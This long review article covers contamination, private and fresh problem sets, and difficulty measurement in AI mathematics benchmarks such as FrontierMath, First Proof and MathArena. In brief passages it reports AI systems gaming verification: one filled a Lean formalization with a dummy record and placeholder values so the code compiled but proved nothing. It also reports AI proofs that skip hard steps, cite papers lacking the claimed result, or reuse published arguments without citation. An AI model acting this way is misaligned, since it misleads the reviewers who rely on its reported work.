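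A proof that was public before a model's cutoff date may not help the model unless it can look the proof up. A Google DeepMind agent's Lean proof of Erdős problem 152, which concerns Sidon sets, had been online since 3 April 2026, more than two months before the earliest cutoff date that Yao and colleagues assign to any of the models. No agent solved the problem in 28 attempts without the live web, so either the proof was missing from the training data or the models couldn't reproduce it. With the live web, 11 of 14 attempts succeeded, each after the agent had opened the problem's page or its discussion thread, which links to the proof.

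The closed-book results as a whole also show no sign that leakage inflated the scores. In the runs shown in the table, the agents solved 13 of 133 eligible tasks (10%) and 6 of the 147 excluded ones (4%). If leaked solutions had driven the results, the success rate should have been higher on the excluded tasks. This comparison is only suggestive, because the excluded problems include many famous conjectures and are probably harder.

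An "open" label can also go out of date quickly. Three runs with web access each produced an accepted proof for one of the ten problems labelled open, but Yao and colleagues report that no agent solved an open problem that lacked a published solution.

### Comparing proofs and training data

Someone with access to a model's training data can search it for the test problems. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) lists audits that do this by looking for runs of words that appear in both. These audits can detect a copied Lean proof but would miss the same argument in different words or another language. Outsiders can't run them on commercial models whose training data is secret.

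Another method is to choose test theorems whose proofs need a lemma that no proof in the training set uses. This prevents a prover from succeeding merely by repeating combinations of lemmas from its training set. It works for a small prover with a known training set, but not for a general-purpose model whose training data may include all of Mathlib.

Comparing a finished proof with the literature requires no access to the training data, and for open problems it is the most informative check. It revealed the precedents for problems 333, 397 and 1089. It can also show that two proofs of the same result are independent in substance. An AI solution to problem 281 differed from the older one in the literature, so the argument may have been new even though the result wasn't. However, the comparison takes a lot of expert time, and failing to find an earlier proof never establishes that none exists.

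These methods all test existing problems for leaks. Benchmark builders can also prevent some leaks by keeping problems private or writing new ones.

### Training on statements without proofs

Most formal benchmarks publish their statements, and a developer can train a model on them even if no proof is available. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a statement many times, Lean checks the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the successful ones. *Pythagoras-Prover* used eight attempts per problem at this stage and rewarded each proof that compiled and matched the statement.

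If a model finds a proof of a benchmark statement during training and the training reinforces it, the model may be able to reproduce that proof in the test. This isn't contamination in the usual sense, because the statement doesn't give away a solution. Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance of proving a statement on each attempt. In 5,000 independent attempts during training, it would find a proof with probability 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%. If it repeats the proof on its first attempt in the test, the benchmark score includes that success but not the thousands of attempts in training.

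Such a score on a known theorem overstates how well the model would do on a similar theorem it had never tried. If the problem is an open conjecture, the proof is a discovery no matter when the model found it, and only the reported amount of computation is wrong. AlphaProof's full system openly does something similar when it continues to train while working on a problem, which is legitimate as long as the developers count that computation as part of the attempt.

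The effect is probably small for conjectures far beyond a model's ability, because a problem that the model never solves provides no successful answers to reinforce during training. *Pythagoras-Prover*, for example, kept a problem for reinforcement learning only if between one and five of eight attempts succeeded. Solved problems and easy open variants are more likely to be affected.

An edit to a public statement can also reveal the answer. When the answer to a yes-or-no question in Formal Conjectures turns out to be no, the maintainers replace the statement with its negation. A model trained on the updated file could learn whether to try to prove or disprove the original statement, even if the file contains no proof.

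Developers can avoid these problems by leaving test statements out of training, as *EvolProver* did with 425 FormalMATH problems while training on others from the same collection. If they train on a benchmark's statements, they should say so and report the number of attempts. Outsiders usually can't check whether a model was trained on the statements or how many attempts were made, so a high score on a public set of solved problems is hard to interpret even when no proof has leaked.

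## Private, newly written and date-filtered problem sets

A solution can't have leaked into a model's training data if only a few people have seen it, or if nobody had found it when training ended. Benchmark builders therefore keep problems private, use theorems that mathematicians have proved but not yet published, take new problems from recent papers, or exclude open problems solved before a model's training cutoff.

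| Design | Can outsiders reproduce a result? | Does every problem have a solution? | Upkeep | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private problems (FrontierMath, ProofBench) | No, only the owner can run the test | Yes, apart from faulty problems | Low, but outsiders can't help find faults | Until the problems leak or the best systems solve them all |
| Solved but unpublished problems (First Proof) | They can inspect everything, but a later run is no longer a clean test | Yes | Ten new problems and about 30 referees each time | One round |
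| Theorems from recent papers (MathArena) | Yes | Yes, if the paper is right | About $100 and a day's review per monthly edition, more for Lean | A few months per edition |
| Conjectures from recent papers (OpenConjecture) | Yes, but answers need expert checking | Unknown | Cheap to collect, expensive to grade | Until someone solves them, with new ones every week |
| Open problems filtered by date (FrontierMath Erdős) | Yes | Unknown | Someone has to track new solutions | The set shrinks with each solution |

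### Private problems and the FrontierMath dispute

Readers of a private benchmark score have to trust the organisation that ran the test. A dispute over FrontierMath showed that this trust also depends on who else can see the problems.

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 but did not disclose OpenAI's support until December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that Epoch AI hadn't told the mathematicians who wrote the problems about the funding. The writer believed that most of these mathematicians expected the questions and answers to stay fully private. The writer had also heard second-hand that OpenAI used the questions and answers to validate its models.

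Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed the funding and the access. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the statements and solutions, except for a set of 50 problems, still in preparation, for which it would get only the statements. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI accepted that it should have told contributors more, since the contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was paying.

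Epoch AI staff said at the time that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Even without training on the problems, a developer with access to them can improve its score by testing several versions of a model on them and releasing the one that does best. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately. But he said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the 50 held-out problems.

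A 50-problem holdout can reveal only a large effect. Suppose a model solves about half of the problems, and its developer has the solutions to 250 of the problems but not to the other 50. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is then √(0.25/250 + 0.25/50), or 7.7 percentage points. The model would have to score about 15 points lower on the holdout for the difference to be statistically significant.

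This kind of holdout would also give a Lean benchmark less protection. A developer who has only the statement of a FrontierMath problem can't tell which of their model's answers are right. With a Lean statement, the kernel can check every attempted proof, so the developer could use the statement for reinforcement learning. A private Lean benchmark therefore has to keep its statements secret as well as its proofs.

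Problems are hard to keep secret because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to the company that runs it. When the organisers of First Proof tested their first questions, they switched off the option to share data for training, but Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI kept them for 30. For the second round they used only services that promised to retain nothing, so they couldn't test the questions on GPT-5.5 Pro.

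Epoch AI has changed its arrangements for Open Problems, its benchmark of unsolved problems, which it owns outright. Anyone can buy access to the verifiers, though so far only OpenAI has. Buyers can check as many attempts as they like, but there is no stored solution to leak.

ProofBench has 100 private problems and 100 public ones. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying et al., 2026), the paper that introduced it, describes how six Lean experts chose problems whose statements and proofs could both be written with the existing Mathlib. At least one other person then reviewed each problem, including its informal proof. The problems come from textbooks and qualifying exams, so privacy protects the Lean versions but not the mathematics. Most systems had no internet access during the test. Aristotle did, because Harmonic's service has no setting to turn it off, and Vals AI found that it had searched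 the web on 60 of the 100 private problems. It solved 46 of those 60 and all of the other 40. It may have searched when a problem was hard, so these figures don't show how much the web helped.

Keeping ProofBench's problems private did not keep the benchmark difficult. In the original paper the best model solved 33.5% of 200 problems, and by the end of October 2026 four systems had solved all 100 problems in the current private set. Privacy also makes faults harder to find. FrontierMath had been in use for about a year and a half before Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of its problems. The Formal Conjectures statements, by contrast, are public, so anyone who notices a mistake can report it.

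### First Proof: solved but unpublished problems

Mathematicians often prove a lemma months before they publish the paper that needs it. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) uses such results as test questions. Each question has a complete human proof, so it is solvable, but no model can have read that proof. The paper presented the first ten questions in February with the answers encrypted, and anyone could try them for about a week before the answers appeared.

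The organisers didn't grade this first round or control how people took part. According to Harvard FAS, some submitted solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes unclear how much the AI had done without help from mathematicians. In later rounds the organisers ran the systems themselves, with one attempt per problem and no human help, and paid experts to referee the results.

| | First batch | Second batch | Third batch |
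|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | February | June | October |
| Length of the human proofs | About 5 pages or less | At most 8 pages | At most 12 pages |
| Systems graded | None | 4 | 5 |
| Referees | None | 30 | 30 |
| Problems solved by the best system, ProofCouncil | No official score | 6 or 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Cost of ProofCouncil's run | | $3,186 | $1,888 |
| Problems solved by OpenAI's model alone | No official score | 4 or 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
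| Cost of that run | | $117 | $36 |

ProofCouncil, built by a team mainly from ETH Zurich, is a program that has several models work on a proof and criticise it. In the second batch it relied mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which was also tested on its own. The other two systems, from UCLA and Princeton, cost $4,799 and about $1,014. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the four systems together solved seven of the ten problems. The problem authors had earlier tried the questions on several leading models, none of which solved any, so the set was harder for those models than an unselected set would have been.

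Jiang and colleagues report that, of the ten problems in the third batch, ProofCouncil solved nine, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Anthropic's Siege three and Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3, none. ProofCouncil cost about 52 times as much as GPT-6 Astra. With so few problems, neither its two-problem lead over GPT-6 Astra nor its five-problem lead over MerLean is statistically significant. Jiang and colleagues warn against pooling the second and third batches, because both the problems and the scoring rules changed.

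An unpublished theorem can still closely resemble a published one. Problem 2 of the second batch, by Richard Schwartz, is a variant of a theorem he had published about how short a paper Möbius band can be for its width. Three systems solved it, all by adapting the published proof, and two of them reused the proof's labels for geometric objects without citing the paper. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. The systems did solve the problem, but their solutions show much less originality than the lack of a published solution suggests.

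First Proof publishes the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports, the programs and the logs. Outsiders can therefore check the judgements in detail, which they can't do for FrontierMath. They can also run the systems again, but newer models may have learned the published solutions, and someone has to grade the new proofs.

Each round also needs new problems, and Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable ones a year. The organisers plan a fourth round for January 2027. Like FrontierMath, the project takes money from companies whose models it tests. First Proof (2026) openly discloses that Anthropic and OpenAI are among its donors, but their donations don't give them ownership of the problems.

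### What human grading gains and loses

First Proof's solutions are informal, so it can use problems that are hard to state in Lean. Problem 3 of the second batch asked which probabilities p make a certain inequality about weighted random sums always hold. The mathematicians who posed it had only a partial answer, covering p up to 10^−46. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for other values, including a family that appeared to be new, and showed that it fails for most values above 1/3, but it didn't find their argument. All three referees judged that ProofCouncil's answer needed only minor revisions. A Lean benchmark would have had to specify in advance which partial answers deserved credit.

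Referees can also judge attribution, and in the third batch they scored it separately from correctness and exposition. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's.

Referees' judgments leave room for doubt that a Lean check of a formal proof would not. In First Proof's second batch, a solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor if the referee was confident enough that a specialist could fix it to accept the correction without checking it. This depends on the referee, and Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that some solutions were close to the line. *ProofCouncil* (2026) gives the system six passes in that batch, but First Proof later stated that the system had improved by two to reach nine, which implies seven.

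AI-written proofs are also tiring to referee. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the proofs tended to cover routine steps in great detail but skip over the hardest ones, sometimes citing a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. A Lean proof can't skip a step this way. To discourage wrong submissions, the third batch introduced negative scores, so leaving a problem unanswered scored better than submitting a bad proof, and Siege left some problems unanswered.

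### New problems from recent papers

MathArena, a testing platform from ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, does not need unpublished work because it uses recently published papers and replaces its problems often. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes three benchmarks: ArXivMath, which requires final answers; BrokenArXiv, which tests whether models notice that a claim they are asked to prove is false; and ArXivLean, which requires Lean proofs.

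A new edition of ArXivMath normally appears every month and is retired after three months. A language model reads the abstracts of new papers and discards about 95% of them, then extracts a question from the full text of each remaining paper. A second automated step checks the question, and a person reviews it. Producing an edition takes about $100 in model calls and one day of the reviewer's time. Testing models on it costs more. Running Gemini 4 Argon cost an average of $11.49 per problem across the MathArena platform, so testing that model alone on a set the size of August's, which had 57 questions, would cost about $650. MathArena skipped the July edition for lack of money.

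ArXivLean comes out only quarterly because formalizing the statements takes a lot of work. One problem from June was to prove that there are infinitely many essentially different ways to arrange 840 equal spheres around a central one in 12 dimensions so that they all touch it. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 25 of the 53 problems in the September edition (47%), Gemini 4 Argon solved 21, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 19, although GPT-6.1 Sol came first on the other two benchmarks.

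Each ArXivLean theorem has a proof in its source paper, so the problems should be solvable unless the paper or the Lean statement is wrong. One of the researchers, who is experienced in Lean, checks the statements and keeps only those whose proofs seem reasonable to formalize. Without this selection, models score close to zero. The 47% solve rate therefore applies to theorems that an expert thought feasible, and is weak evidence of how models would do on new theorems in general.

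Frequent renewal seems to limit contamination. Dekoninck and colleagues found that a model's scores on editions from before and after its release were almost always very similar. If leaked answers had helped much, scores on the older editions would have been higher. ArXivMath scores also correlate strongly (0.95) with FrontierMath Tier 4 scores across 28 models, even though experts wrote the FrontierMath problems and Epoch AI keeps nearly all of them private. This supports using ArXivMath's cheaper method to follow broad progress. It is weaker evidence that the method can separate models of similar ability, because two mathematics tests will usually correlate when the models range from weak to very strong.

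Replacing the problems makes scores from different months harder to compare, especially because MathArena deliberately made its questions harder in August. To compare them, MathArena uses a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability based on which models solved which questions. This lets it estimate how an older model would have done on questions it never attempted. By this method, o4-mini, the best model of May 2025, would score 17.6% on the current problems, compared with 80.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol. These estimates depend on enough models having attempted both old and new questions.

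OpenConjecture collects unsolved conjectures. Every week a program extracts conjectures from new mathematics papers, and a language model judges which ones the papers present as open. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) started with 3,030 conjectures labelled open in the June collection and removed 769 whose source papers weren't mainly about mathematics. A stronger model then rejected 337 of the remaining 2,261 (15%), which shows that the first labels were unreliable.

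Jenne and colleagues drew a random sample of 200 conjectures from the rest and gave them to three increasingly strong OpenAI models in turn, passing on only the unresolved ones. The models produced candidate solutions for 62.5% of the conjectures, with 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. About 84% of these passed a review by another copy of the same model, but no experts checked them. The median cost of an attempt was between $0.41 and $1.71, depending on the model.

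The 62.5% should not be read as a solve rate. Some counterexamples were trivial cases that the conjecture's authors had probably meant to exclude, such as a single-vertex graph. Experts could settle many of these cases, but First Proof needed 30 referees for 39 solutions, and at that rate 125 solutions would need about 96. Lean could check the proofs instead, but someone would first have to formalize each conjecture, and a formal statement that reproduced the authors' oversight would still have a trivial counterexample. OpenConjecture is therefore more useful as a supply of fresh problems than as a finished benchmark.

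### Filtering by date

Testers can keep using a benchmark of open problems after some are solved if they exclude those solved before a model's training cutoff. Adamczewski and Bloom propose this for FrontierMath Erdős. By 29 October 2026, 17 of its 68 conjectures had been solved. The latest published training cutoff among the models they had tested was in June, before any of these solutions, so they have not yet had to exclude any problems.

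A model with a later cutoff may have only 51 of the 68 conjectures left to attempt. With a solve rate of 10%, the standard error would grow from √(0.1 × 0.9/68), or 3.6 points, to √(0.1 × 0.9/51), or 4.2 points. This increase is modest, but if people solved a quarter of the remaining conjectures every three months, about 16 would be left after a year, and the standard error would be 7.5 points. The pace so far may be unusual, because a single OpenAI release in October accounted for many of the 17 solutions.

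The change in difficulty matters more. The 51 remaining conjectures are probably harder on average than the 17 that people or AI systems solved first. Suppose one model solves seven of the original 68, or 10%, and five of those seven are among the 17. A later model that could solve only those same seven would score 4%, because just two of them are among the remaining 51. Scores from different years are therefore not comparable unless the testers recalculate the older ones on the same 51 problems.

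Recalculation introduces its own bias, because the filter removes problems that the older models solved. Suppose two equally good models each have a 10% chance of solving any conjecture. The older one solves about seven, the solutions become public, and the filter removes those seven. The older model's recalculated score on the remaining 61 is necessarily 0%, while the newer one would score about 10% on average. This bias would affect GPT-6 Astra, since both of its successes in the benchmark run are now public. Running the older model again would correct for luck, but the remaining set would still lack the kinds of problem it was best at. The fairest comparison is between models tested on the same list before any of them had contributed solutions to it.

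The filter also doesn't exclude proofs that a company trained on before publishing them, so the October release is a reason to interpret results from OpenAI's later models with extra care, whatever training cutoff the company reports.

### Hidden proofs and no network access

A model that has never seen a solution may still find one during the test. For theorems that already have Lean proofs, testers can replace each stored proof with `sorry` before the agent receives the files. They also have to hide any comments, recorded answers and nearby lemmas that could give the argument away, as well as the project's version history, which an agent could use to restore the deleted text.

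Removing network access prevents the agent from finding other copies. In FrontierMath Erdős, the agent works offline with a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, so it can consult older literature but can't find a solution from 2026. A similar collection made no difference to accuracy in earlier tests on OEIS Open. MathArena also blocks internet access, because its source papers contain the answers, but lets models run calculations on the test machine.

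First Proof could allow web searches in its first round, which is closer to how mathematicians work, because the solutions weren't online. Once the organisers publish the solutions, a search can find them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reuses the graded solutions from the second batch to test whether AI systems can find errors in proofs. The agents could search the web, but the researchers blocked GitHub and First Proof's website, where the referees' reports are. They also checked which other sites the agents had visited. This check is needed because a list of blocked sites can miss copies elsewhere.

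Web access can also change how a model approaches a problem. In the first OpenConjecture run, the models made a median of 40 search queries per conjecture, and some answers looked more like literature reviews than proof attempts. Jenne and colleagues therefore turned off web search for the later runs.

Removing network access and masking do not stop a model from using proofs it memorized in training, so a benchmark that includes solved problems also needs to filter by date.

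## Judging the difficulty of problems nobody has solved

Even if no solution has leaked, what a success shows about an AI system depends on how hard the problem was. Benchmark builders can gauge the difficulty of known theorems by giving them to people and counting how many they prove, as the FATE team did with algebraists. This doesn't work for open conjectures, because nobody has solved any of them. A system that settles two may have done something remarkable, or a specialist could have settled the same two in a week.

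### Four things "hard" can mean

An open problem can be hard because its solution needs a deep idea. Number 571 in Bloom's catalogue of Erdős problems is a good candidate. It concerns the largest number of edges that a graph on n vertices can have without containing a copy of a given graph G. Erdős and Simonovits asked whether, for every rational number α with 1 ≤ α < 2, this maximum grows like n^α for some bipartite G (one whose vertices can be coloured with two colours so that every edge joins different colours). Mathematicians had proved this for many families of α. GPT-6 Astra proved it for every α in this range, and Bloom considers the proof the most difficult of the five that the model found for FrontierMath Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom expect that it will take time to work out how the proof relates to earlier research, so the depth of an idea can be unclear even after someone has found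 it.

A deep idea can be a new technique or the insight that a known technique applies to an unexpected problem. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collects mathematicians' responses to OpenAI's October results. In it, Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick from his own papers in the solutions of two very different problems, and he called the solutions deeply creative.

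A problem can also stay open because hardly anyone has tried it. In November 2025 Aristotle proved a version of Erdős problem 124, about writing whole numbers as sums of powers. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Bloom put the problem at mathematics competition level. Erdős had posed this version in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997, and Bloom had added it to the catalogue without trying to solve it. A harder version, from a 1996 paper, remained open. In the same discussion, Joseph Myers observed that the easier unsolved problems overlap a lot in difficulty with the harder competition problems.

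People also call a problem hard when they mean that it is important. One of OpenAI's October results is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Previously, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing part of the region where they might lie. The result limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8), and many theorems no longer depend on an unproved assumption. These consequences would be just as important if the proof had been easy to find. Leech and colleagues call the result's significance unprecedented if it is correct. They are less sure of its originality because the paper, although it introduces a new sieve, describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

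Finally, a proof can be hard to write in Lean, whatever the difficulty of its ideas.

### 18 pages of proof and 1.2 million lines of Lean

The unit distance conjecture shows how large this extra work can be. Let u(n) be the greatest number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane. For example, u(4) = 5, achieved by the corners of a rhombus made of two equilateral triangles with sides of length one. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that, for every δ > 0, u(n) eventually stays below n^(1+δ). In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed δ > 0, u(n) is at least n^(1+δ) for infinitely many n. Quanta Magazine reports that Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, if a human had submitted it.

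The written proof is 18 pages long. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a later formalization has 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument uses a deep theorem that Mathlib lacked. The paper can cite this theorem, but the Lean version has to prove it. Formalizations are much shorter when they assume the older theorems.

| Formalization | Lines of Lean | Treatment of earlier theorems |
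|---|---|---|
| Full version | 1.2 million | Proves the deep theorem it needs |
| Aleph Prover | About 33,000 | Assumes two |
| *Beyond the Library* | 14,831 | Assumes the same two |

*Beyond the Library* (2026), which describes a system for formalizing research papers, compares the two shorter versions. One is more than twice as long as the other, though both make the same assumptions, so line counts depend heavily on how the code is written. But both are less than 3% of the length of the full version, which suggests that nearly all the code in the full version proves older mathematics.

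An AI system can fail at this task even when it has the complete informal proof. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports an attempt under rules that forbade assuming any earlier theorem. The system replaced the number fields in the argument with a dummy record and filled in the key step with placeholder values. The code compiled but proved nothing about actual number fields, and the run stalled when later steps needed actual ones.

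The effort required also depends on the choice of argument. Levent Alpöge used more elementary mathematics to write a one-page disproof of a version of the conjecture that can be disproved with less than the fixed power gain n^(1+δ). Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* describes a complete Lean proof based on this disproof, with no axioms beyond the standard three.

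FrontierMath Erdős allows $300 per conjecture. A model that already knew the 18-page argument and only had to write the long version could spend one cent per 40 lines. If it failed, that would be little evidence about its ability to find the idea.

Some problems are hard even to state in Lean. In the discussion of problem 124, Kevin Buzzard gave the example of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem. The conjecture is that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve are equal, and Mathlib defined neither quantity at the time.

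### Age, attention and prize money

The age of a conjecture is easy to look up but only shows how long people could have worked on it. Erdős problem 124 had been open for nearly 30 years with almost no attempts, so its age is not evidence of difficulty. Problem 1, which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem", dates from 1931, and its age is evidence of difficulty because several mathematicians had published partial results on it.

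The number of papers on a problem is better evidence because it reflects actual work. But a problem with a large literature may still have a short solution. The Erdős–Sós conjecture, from 1962, is that any graph with n vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k vertices, if n ≥ k. (A tree is a connected graph without loops.) Mathematicians had proved many special cases, and one survey called it among the most tantalizing problems in its field. GPT-6 Astra's proof, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe as surprisingly short and elegant, works by counting:

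1. Arrange the n vertices of the graph in any order, and mark one later vertex that shares an edge with the first. If the graph has m edges, there are 2m(n − 1)! ways to do this.
2. Fix a tree with k vertices. An argument by induction shows that the number of ways is at most (k − 2)n! plus the number in which the vertices up to the marked one contain a copy of the tree starting at the first vertex.
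3. If the graph contains no copy of the tree, this extra number is zero, so 2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!.
4. Dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a graph with more edges must contain the tree.

The induction is the only substantial step. In the discussion of problem 124, James Hanson made the general point that nobody can rule out an elementary three-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

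The attention a problem gets can also be one-sided. Mathematicians generally believed the unit distance conjecture was true, so they may have put much less effort into looking for a counterexample than the size of the literature suggests.

Erdős attached prizes to many of his problems, from $10 to several thousand dollars. He distinguished between "marshmallow" problems, which give a moment's enjoyment, and "acorns", which need deep new insights and lead to further mathematics. UC San Diego's *Erdös' Problems on Graphs* paraphrases him as suggesting that a problem probably needs new ideas if it has defeated the best mathematicians for decades, often acquiring a cash reward in that time. But a prize was one person's estimate, made decades ago, and it reflected importance as well as difficulty, and many good problems never had one.

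Even a reliable measure of importance might not predict which problems are difficult for AI systems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October results include apparent proofs for 90 (18%) of the top 500 open problems in an AI-generated ranking. Overall, the model produced results on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted. OpenAI may have put more effort into famous problems, so the comparison doesn't show that important problems were easier for the model, but it also gives no sign that they were harder.

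### Expert ratings

Experts can directly judge how hard a problem is for people, but that may not match how hard it is for AI models. FrontierMath's Tier 4 was intended to be much harder than Tiers 1 to 3. It was harder for GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 38% on Tier 4 and 50% on the lower tiers before Epoch AI corrected the problems. But Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 and 87% on Tiers 1 to 3, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

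Tier 4 has only 41 private problems, so Fable 5's score on it has a standard error of about five points, and the tier could still be somewhat harder for the model. But the large difference the experts expected is gone. One likely reason is that human experts rate a problem as harder if it requires years of specialised reading, and a model's training data already includes most of that material.

The difficulty of open problems is even harder to judge because the experts don't know the solutions. They also disagree about which problems are worth solving. Bloom wrote in his commentary on Open Problems, in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, that the best one can realistically hope for is that every problem is reasonably difficult and interests at least some mathematicians.

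### Item response theory

The results of earlier AI systems avoid the problem of human judgement. If nine systems out of ten solve one problem and only one solves another, the second is harder for AI. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, turns such results into a scale. In its simplest form, each system has an ability θ, each problem has a difficulty b, and the probability that the system solves the problem is

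P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)).

If a system's ability θ equals a problem's difficulty b, the probability of a solution is 50%. If ability is two units higher, it is 88%, and if it is two units lower, it is 12%. The method estimates θ and b by finding the values that best fit the record of successes and failures. This places systems and problems on the same scale, even if not every system attempted every problem. MathArena uses a similar method to compare scores from different months.

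The method fails for a problem that no system has solved. Suppose systems with abilities 0, 1 and 2 have all failed on it. The probability of three failures would be 93% if the problem's difficulty were 5, and 99.95% if it were 10. This probability keeps rising as the difficulty increases, so the best-fitting estimate is infinite. The failures show that the problem probably isn't easy for these systems, but a conjecture slightly too hard for them gets the same estimate as one that will stay unsolved for a century.

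A statistician can get a finite estimate of an unsolved problem's difficulty by assuming in advance how difficulties are distributed. If all the systems have attempted all the problems, however, every unsolved problem still gets the same estimate, which depends heavily on the assumption. A statistician could also predict difficulty from features such as a problem's age, its field and the number of papers about it, but would have to base the prediction on solved problems, which are probably easier.

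For example, item response theory applied to the first results on FrontierMath Erdős would rate two conjectures as easier than the other 66, but it could not rank those 66 among themselves or rank the four models that solved nothing.

### Bloom's criticism and the choice of 68 conjectures

By 2026, people were informally using the number of solved Erdős problems as a measure of AI progress, which Bloom had criticised. The problems vary enormously in difficulty, importance and how much work people have put into them, but a count gives problem 124 the same weight as the unit distance conjecture. Many of the problems that AI solved had been forgotten until the website made them popular, and their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

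Bloom's website changed 111 problems from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some of these changes came from rediscoveries of older proofs.

FrontierMath Erdős is an attempt to meet this criticism by choosing the problems in advance. In August 2026 the catalogue had 1,217 problems, 652 of them open. Bloom selected 68 conjectures from the 65 problems that seemed to him most difficult and interesting. He required that a human proof or disproof of each would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. Bloom set no target number and no upper limit on difficulty. He also chose problems so that solving one would not immediately solve another, apart from the three conjectures about colouring the plane.

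Bloom did not choose the problems by prize money. The list includes many with large prizes and many with none, and omits some open problems with large prizes. If a problem contained several possible questions, Bloom chose the one that best captured the problem's spirit, usually the hardest.

One conjecture on the list is that only finitely many powers of 2 use just the digits 0 and 1 when written in base 3. Three that do are 1, 4 and 256, which are 1, 11 and 100111 in base 3. Another conjecture is that no three consecutive whole numbers are all powerful. A number is powerful if the square of every prime that divides it also divides it. Both conjectures can be stated in a line with almost no theory, so a reader can't tell from the wording how hard they are.

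Bloom's condition concerns the value of a solution rather than its difficulty, and the short proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture fully satisfies it. Adamczewski and Bloom expected that a solution would very probably contain important new ideas, because most of the problems had received much attention, but they warned that some might have surprisingly simple solutions. The list is therefore better at excluding neglected or unimportant problems than at ensuring that solutions require deep ideas.

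### The protocol and the September results

Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It works as an agent with Lean, Mathlib, Python and a computer algebra system, and can delegate tasks to copies of itself. The attempt ends when Comparator accepts a proof or disproof, or when the agent reaches either limit.

Epoch AI published the first results on 1 September 2026. Only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved any of the 68 conjectures, and it resolved two. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and its successor, 5.1) resolved none.

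GPT-6 Astra's score had to be corrected because OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices, and the test software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that reached the limit had really cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and excluded a disproof of problem 1 because it had cost $405, which was over the limit. The correction isn't perfect, since the model had planned its work around a budget display that still showed about $140 remaining when it had really spent $300.

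Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, many with larger budgets or a different setup. These attempts and the benchmark run together resolved five conjectures and cost over $220,000, of which roughly $20,000 was for the benchmark run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
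| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 (Erdős–Sós) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 concerns sets of n whole numbers, none larger than N, in which different subsets always have different sums. The first n powers of two, starting from 1, have this property, and the largest is half of 2^n. Before 2026, the best construction needed numbers only up to about 22% of 2^n. Erdős conjectured that N could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that N can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n if n is large enough.

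Problem 126 concerns the sums of all pairs of different members of a set of n whole numbers. The question is how many primes must divide at least one of these sums. For {1, 2, 3} the sums are 3, 4 and 5, and the primes are 2, 3 and 5. In 1934 Erdős and Turán proved that the number of primes is at least a constant times log n. Erdős later asked for any bound that grows faster than log n. GPT-6 Astra found three different proofs of much stronger bounds, the best of which is a constant times the square root of n. All three proofs are fairly short and use elementary methods.

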